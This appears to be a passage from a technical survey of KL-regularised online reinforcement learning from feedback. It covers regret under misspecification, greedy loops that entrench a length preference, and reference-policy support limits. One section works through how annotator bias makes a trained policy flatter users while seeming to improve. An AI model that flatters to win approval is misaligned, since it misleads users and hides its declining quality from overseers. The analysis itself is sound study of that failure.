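All these results assume realisability. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop that assumption. They suppose that some reward in the family lies within $\zeta$ of the true one on every prompt and response. Their optimistic algorithm adds $\zeta$ to its bonus and has a cumulative regularised regret of at most order

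$$\frac1\beta\Big[d_E\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\Big].$$

The first term grows slowly with $T$, but the second grows linearly, because the misfit can add up to order $\zeta^2/\beta$ to the bound in every round. With $\zeta=0.1$, this is 0.01 per round at $\beta=1$ and 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$. If $d_E\log(NT/\delta)$ is 1,000, the misfit accounts for most of the bound after 100,000 rounds. For a problem with $H$ steps, the second term becomes $H^3T\zeta^2/\beta$.

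The analysis assumes that the learner observes noisy rewards, not comparisons, and that it knows $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several candidate values and using a model-selection method to choose among them.

A greedy loop can do worse, because the policy determines which data is collected. In the earlier example, the reward model's only feature is length, and A has 100 words, C has 200 and B has 300. If the initial estimate favours long answers, the plug-in policy picks B. Each new comparison is then between B and C, and B wins 62% of the time, which reinforces the preference for long answers. If the initial estimate favours short answers, the policy picks A, and A's wins over C reinforce that preference instead. The loop therefore usually keeps its initial preference. When that preference is for long answers, the regret stays at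 0.5 per round, even though the comparisons are correct on average and the data covers the policy's responses well.

### Errors that new comparisons repeat

Collecting new feedback also cannot correct a bias that annotators have in every round. Suppose they prefer a flattering answer to the usual answers 73% of the time, although its true reward is 0 and theirs is 0.5. The estimated reward for flattery then converges to 1 more than the estimate for the usual answers. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy flatters 69% of the time and its true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.16. The same annotators would still prefer its answers to the reference policy's about 66% of the time, so the policy would appear to be improving steadily.

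Exploration can make annotators' bias towards flattery more harmful. A fixed set of 1,000 comparisons between reference answers has an 82% chance of containing no flattering answer, so the reward model might never learn to reward flattery. Optimistic exploration favours untried answers, so it is more likely to find one that annotators overrate.

### Responses the reference policy never gives

Kang notes that KL-regularised alignment only reweights responses that the base model already supports, so a response with probability zero stays at zero. Xie and colleagues describe XPO as able to explore outside the initial model's support, but their theorem assumes that the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is bounded. The theorem therefore covers only responses that the reference policy can give, even if rarely.

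A language model usually gives every sequence of words some positive probability, so in practice the limit affects very rare responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best penalised policy can make a response at most about 22,000 times more likely than it is under the reference policy. An excellent answer that the reference policy gives once in a trillion tries would therefore appear at most about once in 45 million tries. Missing this answer adds almost nothing to a loop's regularised regret, although its plain regret may be large.
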